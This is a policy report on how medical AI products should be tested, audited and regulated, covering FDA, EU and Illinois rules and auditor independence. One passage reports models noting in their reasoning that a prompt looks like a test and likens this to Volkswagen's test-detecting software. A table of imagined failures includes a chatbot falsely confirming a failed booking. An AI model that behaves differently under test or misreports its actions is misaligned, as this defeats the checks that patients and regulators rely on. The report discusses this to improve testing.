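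This objection is much weaker for products like the sepsis alert than for a general chatbot, where a new model may change the whole conversation. A trial of the alert tests the whole process, in which a nurse gets a message and calls a doctor, who treats the patient. If an update leaves the screen and the number of alerts much the same, and a shadow deployment shows that it catches at least as many cases, most of the earlier evidence still applies.

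Cost is the better objection. Even at $100 per patient, the trial of sepsis deaths would cost about $40 million, and the trial of earlier treatment about $2.3 million. A company of twenty people with no sales probably could not raise $40 million and might struggle to raise $2.3 million. Compulsory trials could therefore leave the market to a few large firms, including those whose older products prompted the demand for better evidence.

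The choice of outcome greatly affects the cost of a trial. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the software and more clinically meaningful outcomes, such as deaths, which have many other causes. Time to treatment is a reasonable compromise for sepsis, because doctors already have good reasons to treat it early. It would be a poor choice if the alert also led to antibiotics for many patients who didn't need them, so the trial should count those patients too.

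Abulibdeh and colleagues' proposal to stage the evidence before, around and after clearance avoids a choice between a full trial and none. Epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) notes that the proposal is modelled on drug development. But the same stages shouldn't apply to every product. A randomised trial should come before general sale when the software replaces a protection that patients already have. MASAI's software removed the second radiologist from most readings, so women would have been worse off if it had performed badly. The same rule should apply to a public chatbot that people may consult instead of a doctor, and a test like Bean and colleagues' is quick and cheap enough to require before sale. Their participants received £2.25 each, and data collection took under two months.

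The sepsis alert adds to normal care instead of replacing it, so it should need less evidence at first. Before sale, the company could run a shadow deployment, a simulation with nurses, and a live study on a few wards to check that staff respond and that false alarms don't overwhelm them. The trial of earlier treatment could follow.

Under this plan, the later trial may never happen. Once the company has customers, a trial can only threaten its income, and a hospital that has paid for an alert won't want to leave it switched off on half its wards. One solution is to build the trial into the installation. A hospital group with 32 wards rarely installs software on all of them at once, so with little added delay it could randomly choose 16 to get the alert first and compare them with the other 16 until they get it too. If the regulator also required every buyer to record the same outcomes, researchers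 could pool the results of many such installations and eventually find out whether the alert prevents deaths.

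## Testing generative AI for medical use

The sepsis alert either sends a message or doesn't, so an auditor can check each result against what happened to the patient. Suppose the company adds a chat window where nurses can type any question about a patient and a large language model, a form of generative AI, writes an answer. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA, which defines generative AI as models that emulate input data to create synthetic content such as text, images or audio.

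The company tested the alert on a fixed list of inputs, but it can't test the chat window that way because it can't list everything nurses will ask. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word combinations. Most are nonsense, but a tester can't assume that two sensible questions with the same meaning will get the same answer.

A generative AI model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 20, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer, the tester would have to ask 59 times.

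Conversations are also hard to test. A nurse's second question depends on the AI system's first answer, so testers can't write the whole exchange in advance. And because many answers may be acceptable, someone has to read and judge each one.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published a discussion paper on these problems on 18 August 2026. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". The agency suggests examining the software somewhat like clinicians, who also can't face every possible case before they qualify.

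The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. By its own account, it proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations about the evidence companies should submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to take the steps it discusses. The agency asked the public 26 questions, including whether it could accept less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, and took comments until 19 October.

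Binding rules may be far off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one product at a time. If it does so again, the first few generative products it clears could matter more to later applicants than its discussion paper on generative AI.

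### The two-axis grid

The FDA outlines a grid for judging the risk of each function of a device. One axis is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on it. The third example below is imagined, and the others are the FDA's own:

| What the function does | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing an action | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
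| Gives information that directs an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Acts alone | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* gives more of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, although both are only information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower than starting the stroke treatment.

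A company can't make its product count as less risky by ending each answer with "talk to your doctor", because the FDA would look at what the answer leads people to do. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chat may begin with general information and end with an instruction. Products for patients may count as riskier than the same products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

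The FDA also counts needless alarm as a harm. Suppose 1,000 people with headaches consult a symptom chatbot, and 10 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would miss none of the 10, but it would send the other 990 unnecessarily.

Covington identifies some large gaps in the grid. The grid does not help developers determine whether a function is a medical device, and it does not match the FDA's three existing risk classes. The agency also has not specified how much evidence each position would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that companies could describe similar products differently, because the boundary between giving information and directing an action is unclear. If a small change in wording greatly reduced the required evidence, companies would design products around the boundary. The Chamber proposes a set of worked examples from different areas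 of medicine, which would be useful and take little work to produce.

### Ten things to test

The FDA would begin with what it calls benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test questions and conversations through the product without involving patients. The paper lists ten elements, and a company would choose those that suit its product's use and risk. The failures in this table are imagined ones for a symptom chatbot:

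| Element | A failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | It keeps reassuring a user whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Staying within its role | A user talks it into recommending a prescription drug, or it refuses an ordinary question about a cold |
| Admitting uncertainty | It gives outdated advice with complete confidence |
| Clinical knowledge | It overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs |
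| Gathering information | It settles on migraine without asking how suddenly the headache began |
| Calculation | It confuses pounds with kilograms when working out a child's dose |
| Communication | It gives correct advice in words the user can't follow |
| Consistency | Its advice changes when the user lists the same symptoms in another order |
| Differences between groups | It does worse with people who write in dialect |
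| Acting through other software | A booking fails, and it tells the user that the appointment is confirmed |

The company would have to test the product as sold, instead of relying on results for the underlying foundation model. Developers usually add their own instructions, filters and reference documents to the model, and any of these can introduce or correct a fault.

Innolitics also reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would put every company's product through the same test. Hospitals could then compare rival products, which they cannot do with the two sepsis products because their pass marks are not comparable.

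### Five ways to confirm the result

Good benchmark results may not carry over to the clinic. The FDA therefore discusses five kinds of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The company runs the product on stored inputs from real patients, with some artificial ones where real data are scarce.
2. The product runs on live cases in a shadow deployment, with its output hidden from the staff.
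3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every product to need the last of these. It also concedes that such studies may be too small to measure benefit to patients in the usual way, and asks how companies should set the sample size.

Testing on stored patient records and running a system hidden from patients both work poorly for chatbots. If a chatbot asks how long the pain has lasted, the record may not contain an answer, and a hidden chatbot can't ask. Actors can reply, but they have learned the case and may describe it more clearly than a worried patient would. Bean and colleagues found that language models playing the patient are no substitute for real users either.

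### Three products on the grid

The table places three imagined products. The last column is a judgment about what would be reasonable, because the FDA leaves this open:

| Product | Position | Plausible evidence before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that summarises a patient's record for a ward doctor | Information only; moderate harm | Benchmarks for knowledge and consistency; doctors compare summaries with stored records |
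| Symptom chatbot for the public | Directs action; severe harm | All the benchmarks except the one for using other software; actors; a randomised study with ordinary users |
| Sepsis agent that orders antibiotics without asking a doctor | Acts alone; severe harm | All ten benchmarks; shadow deployment; a randomised trial |

The summary tool might not legally be a device. If it is, the company could aim to show that fewer than 1 summary in 100 leaves out a critical fact such as an allergy. By the rule of three, 300 summaries with no such omission would be enough. A tool that leaves out a critical fact once in 1,000 summaries would have a 26% chance of failing that test, so the company might plan a larger one that allows a few omissions.

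The chatbot's study with ordinary users could be a quick one based on written scenarios, like Bean and colleagues'.

The agent needs the most evidence because it turns false alarms into treatment. If it ordered antibiotics for everyone the original alert flagged, 93 of every 1,000 ward patients would get drugs for a condition they were not developing. A shadow deployment suits this product well because the hospital can compare the agent's hidden orders with what doctors did. The company could then run a live study in which a doctor approves every order, and let the agent act alone only in a later trial. Since doctors may trust the software too much, the study should include some deliberately wrong orders, with someone ready to stop them before they reach a patient.

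### Marking the answers

Graders need a written marking scheme to assess free text. The FDA suggests that companies fix the scheme and the pass marks beforehand, base the scheme on clinical guidelines or have experts validate it, and use graders who are independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer. According to Innolitics, these expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model), which implies that the FDA might accept an LLM as a grader.

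Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA applications, has asked the agency to accept language-model graders since 2024. It suggests that doctors could mark 1,000 reports and a model could learn from them to mark the rest of 10,000. The saving is real, but rare errors can make the results unreliable. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000 answers, of which 40 (2%) are dangerous. The grader catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones:

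| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 36 | 98 | 134 |
| Passed by the grader | 4 | 1,862 | 1,866 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The grader reports that 6.7% of answers are dangerous, over three times the true rate. The company can correct for this if it knows the grader's own sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

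With the right values, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%. But if doctors check the grader on 1,000 acceptable answers, the margin of error on its specificity is about 1.35 percentage points either way. That alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.5%.

A better use of the grader is to choose which answers doctors read. They could read all 134 flagged answers and find the 36 dangerous ones, then read a random 300 of those the grader passed. If they find nothing dangerous among the 300, the rule of three limits the number of dangerous answers missed to about 1% of the 1,866 passed, or 19. The true rate of dangerous answers is then between 1.8% and 2.7%, and the doctors have read 434 answers instead of 2,000.

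The overall rate at which the grader agrees with doctors is also a poor safeguard. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that people should audit the grader and require an acceptance rate above 95%. In this example, a grader that passed every answer would agree with the doctors 98% of the time and never find a dangerous one. The grader may also make the same mistakes as the product, especially if both use the same foundation model. If both learned an outdated dose from the same source, the grader will mark it as correct. Independence should therefore cover the model as well as its supplier.

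### The median clinician

The FDA mentions two possible comparators for products that answer questions with no single correct answer: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

Comparing a product with a panel of clinicians instead of the median clinician could change whether it passes. If the median clinician chooses the right course of action in 80% of cases, the majority view of three such clinicians judging independently will be right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of cases. A chatbot that is right in 85% of cases would then do better than the median clinician but worse than the panel. In practice the panel's advantage would be smaller, because clinicians tend to find the same cases difficult.

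The company's choice of clinicians also matters. The FDA notes that the company would have to decide between generalists and specialists. For a tool that a doctor will use, the FDA suggests measuring how the doctor and the tool perform together.

The share of correct answers also doesn't measure how harmful the wrong ones are. A chatbot could match the median clinician's 80% and still be far more dangerous if the clinician's mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary appointments and the chatbot's include missed heart attacks. A pass mark should include a separate limit on dangerous answers, however high the overall score is.

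### When a high score misleads

Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, that may include the questions and answers of public medical benchmarks. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions, but 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 300 + 0.8 × 700 = 860, or 86%, and pass a test with a pass mark of 85% that it should have failed. An auditor can check for this inflation by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

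Innolitics reports that the FDA identifies this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks. A common exam would have the same weakness unless the FDA kept the questions secret and regularly replaced them.

The FDA also names saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good products from bad. According to DHInsights, ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, so a pass today provides very little information. Suppose one product scores 98% on 500 questions and another scores 99%. The second makes half as many mistakes, but a gap of five questions could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, a company would need to test each product on about 2,300 questions. Harder questions would help more than extra easy ones, provided they resemble what patients ask.

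A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Exam questions are tidier and more complete than most patients' messages. Some recent general-purpose models generate reasoning before they answer, and this text has included statements that a prompt seems to be a test. That doesn't prove that a medical product would give worse advice in real use. But test detection has made results misleading before. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Testers can make their questions look like ordinary messages and compare the error rate with that in a sample of real conversations. If the product does much worse with real users, its test score is not a reliable measure of its safety.

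### When the supplier changes the model

Most companies that sell a medical chatbot will rent the foundation model from another company. If the supplier updates the model, the chatbot may behave differently even though the seller has changed nothing. The FDA asks how device companies could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

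Innolitics suggested in 2024 that companies could repeat a performance test every night. This should detect a general decline, but it can miss a narrow one. If an update raises the rate of dangerous answers about drug interactions from 2% to 10%, and only five of the 500 nightly questions concern interactions, there is a 59% chance that all five answers will be safe. Repeating the same five questions the next night may not help, because the update could have affected answers about other drugs. A contract offers stronger protection if it requires the supplier to keep the tested version running and to give the company enough notice before withdrawing it to test the replacement.

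The FDA also discusses a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The model's supplier would give the agency confidential information, which device companies could refer to in their applications with the supplier's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that buys the capsules.

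The file could include the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, results for different patient groups, and a promise to announce updates. Knowing the data's origin would help reviewers check for contamination, and the promise would help prevent unannounced changes. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each device company would still have to prove that its own product works.

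The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with many medical customers might file once to avoid answering each of them separately, but medicine may be too small a market to justify the effort for a general-purpose developer. The agency could strengthen the incentive by requiring more testing of products whose supplier has filed nothing.

### The first cleared device with a language model

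A product that uses a language model can already pass FDA review if its purpose is narrow enough. The agency cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, in December 2025. The app's maker announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described it as the first medical software of its kind to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

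A clinician first enters a treatment plan into UpDoc, specifying the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar, and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA counts advice on adjusting insulin as high-risk, but the language model doesn't decide that advice.

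FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. The predicate, the device UpDoc was compared with, is the d-Nav System, an earlier product for managing insulin. The summary lists "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies". The company's evidence consisted of software documentation and usability studies, in which patients and clinicians showed they could carry out the critical tasks safely.

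This is reasonable evidence for the dosing rule, since a programmer can check a fixed formula completely. It is weaker evidence for the conversation, because a correct formula will still produce the wrong dose if a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150 instead of 115. The usability studies may have covered such mistakes, but the summary gives no error rate.

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make later without a new application if the product passes specified tests. The plan allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. No change may alter the dosing logic, and the product must pass every automated test. A new language barely affects the dosing formula, but it could greatly affect how well the language model understands patients. The company should therefore measure recording errors in each new language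 before release.

Other companies can use UpDoc's design, in which a language model talks to the patient and conventional software makes the decision. UpDoc is a poor precedent for the symptom chatbot, in which the language model itself produces the advice.

### Licensing AI like clinicians

Some researchers want to go further and license medical AI roughly as governments license doctors. Innolitics lists a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel among the works the FDA cites. A doctor passes exams, practises under supervision, and gets a licence that a medical board can take away. A chatbot could pass an exam, work for some months with a doctor checking its answers, and then get permission to do a defined job alone.

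RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal in which the FDA, or a new national review board with public and private members, could certify clinical generative AI and withdraw that certification. The power to withdraw it is useful because a chatbot's performance can change after testing.

The main objection is that exams built for people may not predict a model's errors. A few hundred questions can represent a doctor's ability because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can manage kidney failure can almost certainly read a date correctly. Models have less predictable gaps. Awesome Capital's *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes an expert named McCoy on their "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. Bean and colleagues' study supports the objection, since models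 that did well on exam questions were of little help to the people who used them.

A licensed model could also repeat one dangerous mistake with a million people before anyone noticed, whereas a doctor's mistakes harm only that doctor's patients. An exam for AI therefore needs many more questions than an exam for doctors, and more of them should test simple tasks that no examiner would think to set for a person.

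The FDA's ten elements answer part of the objection because they include repeated questions, reworded questions and arithmetic, which examiners mostly assume doctors can handle. The agency borrows the sequence of exam, supervised practice and continuing assessment but does not propose to issue licences. Even so, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, individual states license doctors.

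### Responses to the consultation

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and device companies all commented.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants oversight that depends on risk, which it says would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. It opposes treating software as a doctor, and AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". In June it had already adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A rule that always required a physician would conflict with the top position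 on the FDA's activity axis, where software acts alone.

The Chamber of Commerce's letter draws on feedback from groups including device makers and foundation model developers. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because software can pass a set of tests without having a doctor's general ability. It would prefer companies to test products on specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and report where they are unreliable. This is close to the FDA's list of elements, so the dispute is mostly about what a company could claim if its product passed. The Chamber is right that "competent" would be misleading on a label.

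It also asks the FDA not to assume that products for patients are riskier. A tool that helps someone prepare questions for next month's appointment is safer than one that tells them to change a dose today. But a patient told to act now usually has nobody to check the advice, so the FDA's concern still applies to the symptom chatbot.

Groups representing health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is convincing for testing before sale, because a hospital can't inspect the model or repeat thousands of test conversations. The FDA already expects the device company to evaluate the finished product. But that company may know little more than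 the hospital about a foundation model it rents, so it can take on this responsibility only if its contract with the supplier provides the information and notice of changes it needs.

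## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

The auditor tests the sepsis alert, watches the nurses use it and writes the report. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it has a reason to look for a lenient one. It can do this without bribery, by asking five firms how they would count awkward cases, such as patients who develop sepsis in their first hour on the ward, and hiring the firm whose answer suits it. If each firm has a 20% chance of passing a product that should fail, and the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one of the five will pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

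The auditor also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose that failing the alert would lose an audit firm this client, and with it $500,000 in fees over the next five years. Passing it would cost the firm $2 million in damages and lost business if the mistake came to light, but the chance of that is only 5%. The expected loss from leniency is then $100,000, far less than the fees at stake. In general, leniency pays when

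F > q × L

where F is the future income the auditor would lose by failing the product, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient audit, and L is what the auditor would then lose. Few auditors would do this sum deliberately. But if strict firms keep losing clients to lenient ones, the market ends up in much the same place.

Banning payment by results can still leave auditors with a reason to favour the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor on a fixed fee may believe that future work, or continued access to the developer's systems, depends on favourable findings.

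### Five possible auditors

| Auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What it knows | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The product, in the most detail | Gives in to pressure to launch |
| Government agency | Taxpayers, often with fees from applicants | No applicant, if the check is compulsory; politicians can cut its budget | Many companies' confidential files | Has too few specialists, or grows close to the industry |
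| Designated private body | The developer | The developer can go elsewhere next time; the state can withdraw the designation | The law and similar products | Competes for clients, or checks paperwork and misses the fault |
| Commercial firm | The developer | The developer | Procedures and internal controls | Softens findings to keep the contract, or audits its own advice |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, sometimes developers | The developer, by refusing access | How AI models behave | Is too small, or avoids findings that could cost it access |

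A hospital shouldn't treat a developer's audit of its own product as independent evidence, though such audits are useful because they can find faults early and cheaply. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal audits risk conflicts of interest, while outside auditors may lack critical data. The usual case for letting developers audit themselves is that they know the product best, but giving outside auditors a legal right of access removes most of that advantage.

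A government agency with the power to block a sale is in the strongest position. The sepsis company can't take its application to a rival of the FDA, so F is close to zero. An agency without that power is much weaker. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, works through voluntary agreements with developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably decline to renew its agreement, which gives it some of the power that a paying client has over a private auditor.

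Brundage and colleagues note that a non-profit that refuses donations and fees from developers may still feel pressure to soften its conclusions, because it needs their cooperation to see the next model. Non-profits are also small. In January 2026, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. The paper suggests that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

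*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team with the same boss, then by a separate organisation that the developer pays. The top grade is for an auditor that someone other than the developer appoints and pays, and that has enforceable access rights. The paper places most third-party audits of algorithms in the second-highest grade, which means the developer still controls the auditor's contract.

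The paper also considers a kind of dependence that has nothing to do with money. Any AI model that an auditor uses may share the product's blind spots, just as a language model that grades a chatbot's answers may. If the product's own checks miss a fault with probability p₁, the auditor's model misses it with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two misses, the chance that both miss it is

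p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. An auditor testing the chat window should therefore disclose which models it used.

### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before anyone sells a high-risk system. The two main routes are self-checking and assessment by an outside body.

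Under internal control, the developer checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outsider has to examine the system before the developer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

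In the other route, the developer applies to a notified body, which an EU state has designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. It then issues or refuses a certificate. The developer chooses the body and pays its fees.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Notified body, as part of the assessment under device law |
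| CV-screening tool | Internal control |
| Software that scores people's credit | Internal control |
| Software that identifies people by their faces | The developer's choice if it has fully applied recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body |

The company that sells the CV-screening tool can therefore approve its own product, even though the tool can deprive people of their livelihoods. EU legislators justified this partly on the grounds that outside certifiers had limited experience beyond product safety, and described it as suitable for an initial phase. That was a fair reason to start with internal control, but outside certifiers will have little opportunity to gain the experience if nobody has to hire them for recruitment software.

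For medical devices, EU law limits shopping around. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. But it can still ask around before it applies and choose the body with a reputation for being the most accommodating. EU law also generally bars the same person from leading a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row.

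The EU has also had trouble finding enough auditors. By 2025, member states had designated about 50 notified bodies under the current medical device regulation, and not all of them covered every type of device. Certificates commonly took more than a year, according to the European Commission's surveys of these bodies, while the median time for an ordinary FDA clearance of an AI device was under six months. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because the notified bodies could not process the applications in time. If legislators make audits compulsory before there are enough auditors, they may have to delay either products or the law.

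Designation does not guarantee a good audit. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system, and the company had hidden the silicone before inspections it knew were coming. An auditor of the sepsis alert could make a similar mistake by reading its maker's test report without rerunning the test.

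### The yearly audit in Illinois

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, as the first US law to require large AI developers to undergo third-party audits. The statute that the Illinois General Assembly passed contains these provisions:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
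| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| Competence | The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models |
| Financial interests | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other |
| Pay | The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results |
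| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which covers the developer's safety framework and transparency reports. The auditor must also explain any material deviations, recommend any needed improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. It must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list the people who worked on the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

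This is a yearly audit of compliance, not a test that a product must pass before sale. A developer could release a model in February and hire its auditor in November. A bad report does not by itself force the developer to withdraw anything, although the state attorney general can seek penalties if the developer has broken its safety framework. The developer writes that framework, and although the law specifies the subjects it must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, it lets the developer set the thresholds. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

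The independence rules are a useful minimum, but they barely change F. The developer can replace a strict auditor every year. The statute does not define "financial interest", and the term probably doesn't include the hope of another contract, because otherwise few auditors could work for the same developer twice. The statute also doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Its penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under it, though the auditor could still be sued under other laws. Even for a developer at the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

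It is also unclear who could do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) reports the complaint that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins make the milder point that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to agree on criteria, and if regulators take no part, the companies being audited will have a large say in what they are.

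### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that it calls for:

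1. Controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

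The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that nothing specifies when the auditors must finish.

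Awkwardly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. A company could have its auditor help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging controls it had helped design.

The most common criticism is that the Accord has no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

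Both pieces come from people who sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance. Mandatory accreditation would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Their criticism is still correct, and anyone can check it against a two-page document. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), from a trade publication that does not sell audits, also notes that the Accord names no auditors. The critics' commercial interest matters more when they propose a solution, since an audit firm is unlikely to suggest that a regulator choose the auditor and set the fee.

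### Making leniency unprofitable

Audit firms tend to prefer accreditation as a remedy. An outside body checks that an auditor has the necessary skills and procedures, and can withdraw its approval. This keeps out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing accreditation raises L. But accredited firms still compete for the same clients, so accreditation does little about F. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside a developer should, at a minimum, have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. These terms make pressure from the developer easier to resist and detect, but the developer can still decide not to invite the evaluators back.

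Regulators can also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite limits of 10% or 15% of annual fees in other fields. Auditors of frontier AI would find such limits hard to meet. If one firm audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would supply 17% of its income. An auditor of medical devices could meet the limits easily because it has hundreds of possible clients.

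Compulsory rotation reduces F by ending the contract whatever the auditor finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that each new auditor then has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. That is a serious drawback for a yearly audit of a frontier developer, but it matters much less for the sepsis alert, which needs one full audit before sale. Rotation doesn't stop the company from choosing a lenient firm for that one audit, though.

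To keep companies from choosing their own auditors, a regulator can assign one from an approved list when a company applies. If companies also pay into a common pool and the regulator pays the auditors from it, no auditor loses income by failing a product. Brundage and colleagues discuss such pools, along with payment by insurers, by businesses that use AI, or through an industry levy. They do not recommend a single option, because the evidence is limited, but they consider insurers and regulators especially promising as payers.

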